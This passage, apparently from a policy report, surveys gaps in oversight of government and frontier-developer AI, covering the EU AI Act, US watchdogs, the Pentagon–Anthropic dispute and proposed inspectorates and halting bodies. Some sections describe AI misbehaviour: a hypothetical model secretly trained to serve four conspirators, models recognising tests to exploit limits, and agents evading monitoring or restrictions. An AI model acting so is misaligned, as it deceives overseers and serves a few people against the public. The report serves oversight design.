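Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. For example, the Act applies when police use a city's facial recognition cameras to look for a kidnapped child, but not when an intelligence service uses the same cameras only to follow a suspected spy.

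The EU AI Act does not cover military and national security uses of AI, mainly because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The Act's recitals add that international law is a better framework for AI used in lethal force, and that intelligence work has its own needs and national rules. The limit on EU powers does not mean these uses need no supervision, but it leaves each government to decide whether anyone supervises its own armed forces and intelligence agencies.

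The EU AI Act covers police and border agencies but makes concessions to them. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious cases. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police and border agencies also register their high-risk systems in a closed section of the EU database, so journalists and defence lawyers cannot look them up.

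These agencies will in one respect face a stricter overseer than companies do, because the authority that supervises their high-risk systems must be the national data protection authority or a body with the same legal independence. A minister therefore cannot fill the role. Most of the duties the authority will enforce begin in December 2027.

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets the main rules for agencies' own use of AI. If a system significantly affects people's rights or safety, the agency must test it, assess its likely effects and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems, which include military command networks and weapons. For other systems, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would impede critical operations. The executive branch therefore writes the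 rules, applies them and grants the exceptions. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons similarly required approval only from the department's own senior officials.

### Courts, committees and data protection authorities

Courts can order a government to stop using an AI system, and ministers cannot easily dismiss judges. But somebody has to bring a case, and people rarely know that a secret system has affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and others who sued could not show that the government would intercept their messages.

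European judges have been more willing to hear such cases. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security, and in 2021 its court ruled against Britain's former system of bulk interception, partly because a minister rather than an independent body had authorised it.

Legislative committees can ask about programmes that never reach a court, and they can cut an agency's budget. However, they depend on the agency for information, and the president's or prime minister's party often holds the committee majority. The relationship can also turn hostile. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency staff had improperly accessed computers that a Senate committee was using to investigate CIA torture.

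Data protection authorities in the EU can inspect public bodies and often fine them. In 2021 Sweden's authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor because officers had unlawfully used Clearview AI, a face recognition app. These authorities are independent and have technical staff, but EU data protection law does not cover national security.

### Inspectors general after January 2025

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse from inside a US department. The law gives the office access to the department's records and requires it to report to both Congress and the department's head. An inspector general could therefore check whether the department had tested an AI system before using it to cut off benefits, without waiting for a victim to sue.

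On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's, citing "changing priorities". The law allows a president to dismiss inspectors general but requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again.

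The inspector general offices still function. In December 2025 the Pentagon's office, led by an acting inspector general, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned strike over the messaging app Signal. But some of the new inspectors general are close to the people they oversee. Cheryl Mason, whom the Senate confirmed as inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025, had been an adviser to the department's secretary.

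The secretary of defense can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general that touches on intelligence or operational plans if national security requires it, but must then give Congress the reasons. An inquiry into how AI selects targets would probably touch on both intelligence and operational plans.

### A civil liberties board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes. It should have five members, with no more than three from one party. Its January 2014 report on the secret bulk collection of Americans' phone records illustrates the board's value. A majority of three to two concluded that the programme had no adequate legal basis. The board could not find a single case in which the programme had changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme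 the next year.

In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One of them, Travis LeBlanc, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. The Record reported that with one member the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved. A new inquiry into intelligence agencies' use of AI would therefore have had to wait.

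Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) describes a May 2025 ruling that two of the dismissals were void. An appeals court suspended the ruling that July. By April 2026 the board again had only one member, Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

That month the board published a report supporting Section 702, the law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Americans' messages with those foreigners end up in the same databases. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, dismissed the report as the work of a Trump appointee, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board replied that its professional staff produce reports under rules a full board adopted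 in October 2024.

That is a fair answer to the charge that one person improvised the procedure, but it does not replace the disagreement that a board with members from both parties can produce, as it did in 2014. The gap also matters abroad. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a meeting with an EU commissioner about the board's continuing role in safeguarding personal data that European companies send to the United States.

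### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Britain's equivalent has considerably more power. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, leads a group of judicial commissioners who supervise surveillance by intelligence agencies, police and other public bodies. For the most intrusive methods, a minister signs a warrant, a judicial commissioner reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate, and the agency cannot begin without the commissioner's approval. In urgent cases the agency can begin before the review, but a commissioner must decide within three working days.

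| | US civil liberties board | British commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove a member or the commissioner | In practice, the president | Both Houses of Parliament, with narrow exceptions such as a prison sentence |
| Can stop surveillance before it starts | No | Yes |
| Access to secret material | Legal right to agencies' records | Legal right to documents, and to help with using agencies' systems |
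| Publication | Publishes unclassified reports | Reports every year; the prime minister can remove sensitive passages |
| Covers weapons that use AI | No | No |

The commissioner also has a panel of technical advisers, which is useful as the agencies work more with AI. A 2024 amendment made it easier for the agencies to keep large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly so that they could train AI on the data. A judicial commissioner must approve each category of data, but the agencies can then add datasets to it themselves, so the commissioners have to use later inspections to find any that do not belong.

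An inspector can still miss what an agency conceals. MI5, the domestic security service, broke the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data for years, and the commissioner, despite having a legal right to information, did not find out until MI5 disclosed the problem in 2019. In 2023 a special tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully since 2014 and that ministers had approved some warrants unlawfully. The government also funds the commissioner's office. The office mostly oversees surveillance, so it could not examine a system that chose military targets or flagged people for benefit fraud.

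### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the United States, the supplier Anthropic briefly became one of the more visible checks on military AI. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to use its model Claude for tasks such as offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

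In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, using two laws that allow the government to exclude dangerous suppliers. Lawfare reported only one known earlier public use of either law.

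Hegseth made the decision with little supporting advice. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Pentagon regulations instead required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, and it helped test each new model before use. The record contained no explanation of why that testing was inadequate. Hegseth also omitted the legally required discussion of milder measures from his notices to Congress.

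The Pentagon had a serious argument. An army that depends on a model cannot easily let its supplier decide which lawful missions the model may support, and a supplier could train new restrictions into the next version. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

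Two federal courts reviewed the designation and reached opposite results, largely because Congress had worded the two laws differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Court | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
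| View of Anthropic's restrictions | Open contract terms are not sabotage | A supplier can "manipulate" a product without bad motives |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |

*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the appeals court for turning a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure suppliers. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading makes it more dangerous for a company to refuse a government, and such refusals are one of the few obstacles to a leader who wants to use AI to concentrate power.

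The label remains in force under the second law. In April the appeals court refused to suspend it during the case, giving more weight to the military's needs in an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the California ruling was still in effect when the appeals court upheld the label.

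The judges were independent, and they heard from experts who had no part in the decision, including retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google. But they reviewed only the penalty, and neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that attack without human approval.

A supplier's contract is a poor substitute for public rules on such uses. The company cannot verify that the customer follows the terms, and it can change them to win business. A competitor can also take its place. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

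### How the government blocked and reopened Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the government used a different power, export controls, to block the same company's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The models began to return on 1 July after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Commerce formally made the decision, but other parts of the government were involved. Transformer's list of officials in the first discussions includes the National Cyber Director, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the head of export controls and three White House aides. Chris Fall, who led the government's testing centre, is not on the list, but he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. His centre appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline,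 so the officials had access to expert evidence, though it apparently had little influence.

Even the reason for the controls is uncertain. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government had still not told Anthropic why it had acted. Before the models returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*), which suggests that officials were worried about hacking.

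No independent body is publicly known to have reviewed the decision. Four House members sent a letter about it, but the letter could not compel an answer, and export law rules out most court challenges. The controls may well have been justified, since it is reasonable to delay a model that can find and exploit software flaws, but outsiders cannot judge that without knowing the government's reasons. In the Pentagon case, by contrast, the law let Anthropic sue, and the lawsuit forced the government to produce Michael's memo.

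### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The EU, Britain and the United States signed the treaty on the first day. It requires AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

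Article 26 of the treaty requires each state to have at least one body that monitors compliance, and to ensure that this body works independently and has the powers, expertise and money it needs. The treaty does not specify who should appoint the body's head or whether the body must be able to stop a system. A state could designate an existing data protection authority or human rights commission.

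For private companies, each state chooses between applying the treaty's obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures" against the risks. This made the treaty easier to sign for states that did not want to regulate their AI companies, but it also lets two states treat the same company very differently.

The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. In practice, each government will decide what counts as national security, at least at first. The treaty has no court of its own, so states report their progress to a conference of all the parties.

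The treaty takes effect once five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, none had done so. Even in force, it would add little to the EU AI Act within the EU. It could matter more in countries without a comparable law, where it would oblige governments to create or name an independent overseer for AI in areas such as welfare and education.

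### Secrecy and cleared reviewers

Governments often argue that outsiders cannot review secret uses of AI. Their concern is reasonable, because a leaked test report could show an enemy which vehicles a targeting system fails to recognise, and a reviewer who does not know how soldiers use the system might misread its error rate.

Governments already share secrets with outsiders whose help they need. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and private cloud companies help test its models before military use. If a supplier's engineers can handle this information safely, an overseer's engineers should be able to as well. The British commissioners routinely read secret warrants. For police systems, the EU AI Act lets a supervisor's staff read files that never leave police premises, but only staff with security clearance.

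But requiring a security clearance gives the government power over the reviewer. The executive decides who gets one, and American courts have been reluctant to question its decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). In 2025 Trump revoked the clearances of several political opponents. Judges and members of Congress are less exposed to this pressure because their office gives them access to secrets. Britain's commissioner is also less exposed, because a statute requires the agencies to provide whatever the office needs for its work.

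Reviewers who work in secret can also become too trusting. Starting in 2006, a special US court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013, and an appeals court ruled in 2015 that it went beyond what the law allowed. The special court's judges had all the access they needed, but they usually heard only from government lawyers, and nobody outside could check their reasoning. Congress has since let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties.

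Much of the evidence about a government's AI is less sensitive than an informant's name. A reviewer could publish how often staff overruled a system's recommendations, or whether the agency tested it before use, without revealing a target or a source. Speed is a harder problem than secrecy because no outsider can approve each decision of a system that picks targets in seconds. A reviewer has to test such a system before deployment and examine its logs afterwards, which requires the military to keep them.

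## What a complete oversight architecture requires

Existing institutions can examine some of what companies and governments do with AI. The gaps are easier to see if we consider each of the six jobs of oversight for each of the three possible holders of concentrated power: a company, a government, and the two acting together.

### Who does each job today

| Job | A frontier developer | A government | Both acting together |
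|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | EU: EU legislators and the Commission. US: California, joined by New York and Illinois in 2027 | EU: EU legislators, except on defence and national security. US: the White House and agencies themselves | EU: empty for national security. US: empty |
| Obtaining information | EU: AI Office. US: state governments, through incident reports | EU: data protection authorities and parliaments. US: inspectors general and Congress | EU: AI Office, from the company only. US: Congress |
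| Testing | EU: AI Office. US: the government's testing centre, if the developer agrees | EU: national authorities, outside defence and national security. US: agencies themselves | EU: AI Office, for models on the market. US: empty |
| Deciding | EU: Commission. US: Commerce Department, through export controls | EU: data protection authorities and judges, outside national security. US: agencies themselves | EU: Commission, for models on the market. US: empty |
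| Punishing | EU: Commission. US: state attorneys general | EU: data protection authorities, in many states. US: Congress, through budgets | EU: Commission, company only. US: state attorneys general, company only |
| Hearing appeals | EU: Court of Justice. US: courts, but rarely on export orders | EU: national courts and the European Court of Human Rights. US: federal courts | The same courts, if somebody finds out and sues |

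The table overstates coverage, because American agencies often check themselves and courts act only when someone brings a case. Joint action by a company and a government is the least covered. In the United States, no outside body sets rules for such an arrangement, tests its models or decides whether it may continue. Criminal law still applies, but federal prosecutors work under the president.

### How one study scores the same institutions

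An oversight body can exist and still work badly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies six standards from political theory to six AI governance arrangements, including the EU AI Act, UK AISI and developers' voluntary commitments, and rates each arrangement on each standard as strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Dimension | What it asks | EU AI Act | Voluntary commitments |
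|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do decisions rest on reasons that the people they bind could accept? | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Must those in charge explain themselves to a body that can punish them? | Strained | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the AI? | Adequate | Strained |
| Non-domination | Can affected people challenge decisions? | Strained | Failing |
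| Subsidiarity | Does each level of authority do what it does best? | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Would oversight survive the failure of one part? | Adequate | Failing |

The EU AI Act loses marks for relying on self-assessment and on national authorities that many states had not yet named. Voluntary commitments do worst because developers write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results. They still score higher on corrigibility than UK AISI, which fails because it cannot compel developers to act. Rost gives developers credit for being able to fix their own models, but concedes that "failing" would also be a reasonable rating. "Failing" would be the better rating for judging independence.

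Rost alone devised the framework and gave all 36 ratings, and calls three of them borderline. With only six cases, Rost cannot tell whether oversight is weaker for frontier AI because the models are so capable or because the institutions are so new. The EU AI Act ratings also predate the Commission's August 2026 powers. The sample's only example of a government using AI is criminal sentencing, so the scores are weak evidence about oversight of armies or intelligence agencies.

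Rost's most useful hypothesis is that corrigibility and resilience depend mainly on institutional design. For example, a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the model works. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to secure, because people must understand a decision before they can challenge it.

### Seven bodies that would fill the gaps

| Body | Appointment | Funding | Access | Power | Existing model |
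|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Through the legislature, for a fixed term | Compulsory levy on developers | Permanent, equal to that of the developer's own risk staff | Examine, publish and refer cases | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
| Assigned auditors | A public body picks them from a licensed pool | The same levy | Records, staff and models relevant to the audit | Give an opinion or refuse to | Gujarat's reformed pollution audits |
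| Halting body | Executive, with the legislature's consent | Public budget | Findings of inspectors and auditors | Order a short stop, which a court can end or extend | The US drug regulator's recall power |
| Incident investigator | A board drawn from several parties | Public budget | Sites, logs and witnesses | Publish causes and recommendations | NTSB |
| Cleared watchdog | A senior judge whom only the legislature can remove | Budget that the legislature sets | Secret contracts, systems and logs | Approve or refuse the most intrusive uses | Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
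| Reporting channel | An agency outside the developers and their regulator | Public budget | Whatever employees send | Forward reports and protect names | NASA's aviation reporting system |
| International inspectors | A board of member states | Members' contributions | Declared chips and data centres | Report breaches to members | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

Few of these proposals specify both who would appoint a body's head and who would pay for it. The table fills those gaps with rules from existing institutions.

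### Inspectors inside the developer

A test of a finished model cannot show how a developer uses AI internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends permanent teams with the same access as employees who do similar work. At a minimum, the teams would check whether monitoring catches harmful behaviour by internal agents, whether agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models stay aligned throughout their use. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

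Two trials in 2026 showed that such inspections can work but are still limited. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

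Charnock and colleagues propose that inspectors take a serious concern first to a senior employee, then to the board, and to the government only if those fail. That would be too slow if the senior employee or the board were involved, so inspectors also need the right to go straight to an outside authority. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that embedded evaluators lack three things that bank supervisors have: funding that the supervised company cannot withdraw, an agreed series of steps from a question to an order, and the power to act.

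The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission typically keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, according to ABC 17 News. Bennett, on the forum LessWrong, thinks their physical presence matters less than their wide access to information and deep knowledge of one organisation. Evidence from banking supports close contact. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarises research showing that examiners provide information missing from public data, and that visiting the bank makes their work more informative. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours regulating a developer's activities as a whole, since some dangers, such as insider sabotage, are not properties of any model.

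But inspectors and their superiors must be willing to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023, and had used many of its powers but never the strongest.

### Auditors whom developers do not choose

Inspectors would monitor a developer day to day, while auditors would periodically give a formal opinion on whether it had followed the rules. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The letter does not specify who should choose the auditors.

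Illinois will let developers hire and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects those auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Anthropic's draft bill would also let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would not stop a developer from replacing a harsh evaluator the following year.

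Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the government would oversee. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he compared it to FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. If payments were compulsory, pooled funding would keep any single developer from punishing an evaluator. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, prefers a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition may improve testing methods, but catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could go undetected for years. In Gujarat, auditors of industrial plants reported more honestly when the plants neither chose nor paid them and a second team rechecked their work. This evidence favours assigning auditors to AI developers too.

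### A power to halt, with quick court review

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a short list of actions that someone outside the developer could stop. Their examples are starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. An emergency stop would be brief unless an independent body extended it, and the developer could appeal quickly. The overseer would also have to record its decisions not to act, so that those decisions could be challenged too.

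They would begin with a contract, because developers could sign one before a legislature acts. They concede that a developer could withdraw from it rather than accept a stop and lose years of work, so lasting oversight needs a statute. A statute would also constrain the government. Bullock objects that, even if the danger was real, officials improvised the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and gave Anthropic no due process. In August, ARI said the administration regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria".

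A government's power to block a model covers only the dangers described in its legal trigger. Bot Mutiny reports that under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that secretly obeys the developer's chief executive is not evading the developer's controls, so the law should list undisclosed loyalties as a separate ground for a halt.

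A halting body could not review every small update. Rost recommends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s method of letting makers of medical AI specify in advance which changes they may make without a new review. But Rost warns that a model able to recognise tests could also exploit limits set in advance.

### Investigators, a cleared watchdog and a safe way to report

*Beyond Training* (2026) relays Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should follow aviation in keeping incident reports separate from legal liability and giving investigations to an independent authority. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes letting one agency find the cause of an incident and order security changes. This would be faster than dividing the two jobs, as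 aviation does, but the agency might later have to investigate its own orders.

Secret government programmes need a reviewer who can read classified material. The limits that suppliers put in their contracts are a weak substitute, and they are becoming weaker. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Rosenbacke and colleagues want every military or intelligence programme that uses frontier AI to keep a record of its main decisions. The government could classify the contents but not the fact that the record exists, and legislatures could make funding depend on keeping it. A watchdog like Britain's commissioner, but whose remit also covered weapons and welfare, could then read the records.

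Employees need protection even when the danger they report breaks no law. Bullock criticises the draft Great American AI Act because it protects only people who report a violation of federal law. He prefers a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that also covers substantial and specific dangers to public safety or national security. Aviation has a model for receiving such reports. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential accounts from pilots and others and removes their names before sharing them. An AI channel should forward each serious report to at least two bodies with different superiors, so that no single official can suppress it.

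### Verification between countries

No national inspectorate can enter a foreign developer's offices without permission. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes several proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Robinson (2025), for example, wants the United States and China to start negotiating at once and establish a first version by 2028.

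The IAEA verifies that a country's declarations are correct and complete, an approach that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts to AI. Inspectors could check that declared chips do the declared work, and could also look for undeclared data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests identity checks on cloud customers, tamper-resistant monitoring of chips, and physical audits.

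The same paper credits the IAEA with finding undeclared Iranian facilities and errors in North Korea's declarations. The agency has been less successful at getting countries to stop violations. Rost rates its accountability strong but its corrigibility strained, because a country can leave the underlying treaty with 90 days' notice and any of five powers can veto sanctions at the UN Security Council. North Korea left the treaty in 2003. The agency's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations.

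AI models are also harder to inspect than nuclear facilities. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but a test that fails to find a dangerous ability in a model does not prove that the model lacks it. An AI treaty would therefore have to limit things that inspectors can measure, such as chips and electricity use. Even those limits would be difficult to verify if governments spent billions of dollars on cheating, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes they might. By contrast, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers are fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear safety rules to oversee AI within one country.

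The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to UN figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. A treaty between the two could cover most of this capacity, but they are building rival institutions. By July, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that countries first regulate their own developers, allies align their rules, and an international agency then monitors them. Countries that joined would get access to advanced chips in return. This gradual route seems more realistic than starting with a global treaty, though the paper notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build.

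### Why one authority should not control every check

Suppose that three bodies each miss 30 percent of violations. If they fail independently, all three miss the same violation 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the time, or 2.7 percent. Now suppose that one authority appoints all three and disables them together a fifth of the time, perhaps by dismissing their heads. The share of violations they miss becomes

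0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent.

Adding a fourth body under the same authority lowers the share of violations missed only to 20.6 percent. Improving the original three so that each misses just 10 percent lowers it to 20.1 percent. Moving one of the three out of the authority's reach lowers it to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 8 percent, because that body still catches 70 percent of violations when the other two are disabled.

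The numbers are invented, and real bodies can fail together even if they are appointed separately. They may hire from the same few companies or use tests that the same model has learned to recognise. One fifth may also be too low in the worst cases, because an authority has the most reason to disable its overseers when it is breaking the rules itself.

Having separate bodies also increases false alarms. If three bodies could each halt a release, and each independently halted 5 percent of safe models by mistake, together they would stop about 14 percent of them. Many bodies should therefore be able to investigate and publish their findings, with only a few able to halt a release, and courts should correct mistakes quickly.

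### A secret arrangement, now and under the full set

Suppose the chief executive of an American AI developer makes a secret deal with three officials at an intelligence agency. The agency will buy the company's next model and use it to advise other departments. In certain disputes, the model will favour these four people and tell them what it learns. An engineer in on the deal adds the necessary training examples, and a colleague notices the unexplained data.

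Under today's institutions, the arrangement could survive every stage:

1. Reporting: California's law protects the colleague only if their job covers safety incidents and they reasonably suspect a violation of that law or a catastrophic danger. Favouring four people may be neither. The colleague could write to a federal authority, but would not know whether the officials had allies there.
2. Testing: the government's testing centre concentrates on hacking and weapons, and its leaders answer to the administration. The company chooses its own auditor and decides what to show it.
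3. Purchase: the agency approves the model itself, because the general rules for federal AI exclude intelligence agencies.
4. Use: an inspector general or a congressional committee could investigate if either had a reason to look. Nobody can sue over an arrangement they do not know about.

The EU's AI Office could examine the version sold in Europe, but the company could leave the hidden loyalty out of that version. Outsiders may never learn of the deal unless the colleague speaks out. If that happens, California might fine the company for breaking its safety framework, but no independent body could clearly stop the agency from using the model.

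With the full set of bodies in place, the case could go like this:

1. Inspectors see a log of changes to the training data. They find the unexplained examples in a routine sample, or the colleague reports them through the protected channel.
2. Assigned auditors examine the training data as well as the model, and find the hidden loyalty.
3. The chief executive claims that the data belong to a classified programme. The cleared watchdog asks the agency for the authorisation and finds that only the three officials signed it.
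4. The halting body orders the company to stop delivering and using the model. A judge with access to the secret evidence hears the company within days and extends the order.
5. The investigator finds out how the model passed the company's own checks and whether inspectors missed earlier signs.

International inspectors would contribute little, since a few training examples require no extra chips. The plot could still succeed if the engineer disguised the examples so well that the colleague never noticed them. It would also be harder to stop if the president took part, because he could dismiss the head of the halting body. At least one body outside his control, such as a state attorney general, should therefore be able to ask a court for the same order.

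### Cost, leaks and delay

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much stronger American testing centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The other bodies would add to this, but the sums are small compared with what the industry spends. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed $517 billion of computing agreements in eleven months. Running the centre for ten years at $155 million a year would cost about 0.3 percent of that.

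The burden on smaller companies is a stronger objection. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier tier. A levy based on revenue would reduce the problem. Khan also suggests that government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private profession, since there are only about five frontier developers.

More inspectors mean more people who could leak a developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site is safer than working remotely because sensitive material stays in the building, though evaluators there may also see things unrelated to their task. They recommend vetting and supervising evaluators, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Government testers who need a model's weights must host a copy that foreign spies would want to steal. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a facility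 for this testing with no outside network connection. It could be fairly small, since testing would need an estimated 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 16,000 for training Meta's Llama 3.1.

Inspections can also delay releases, although a permanent team would not have to learn a company's systems from scratch each time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking falls behind, the developer carries unresolved problems into the next model. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised agent traffic in May 2026, but the company did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Supervision also has drawbacks. Banking research summarised by Columbia SIPA finds that early intervention makes credit harder to get, although it lowers the cost of resolving failed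 banks.

### Foreign rivals and capture

A country that halts its own developers may give foreign rivals time to catch up. This concern applies mainly to the power to halt development, since inspections, reporting channels and investigations need not slow it much. Rosenbacke and colleagues would activate their contractual stops only after an agreed number of developers had signed, much as some treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. That would protect the first company to sign, but it would not bind a developer in a country that stayed out. A government could reasonably weigh foreign competition in deciding how long a halt should last, but competition is a poor reason to avoid investigating whether a model is dangerous or secretly loyal.

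Capture is harder to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and doubts that a federal review under industry influence would be any better than relying on executives. Khan adds that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. American law normally requires agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and give reasons, and Khan would apply the same requirements to AI standards.

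Politicians can weaken inspectors as well. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the nuclear regulator's rules and required faster licensing. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the regulator was close to finalizing plans to cut safety and security inspections. An AI inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one would need its inspection schedule and funding set in statute, though a later legislature could still change them.

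### Who oversees the overseers

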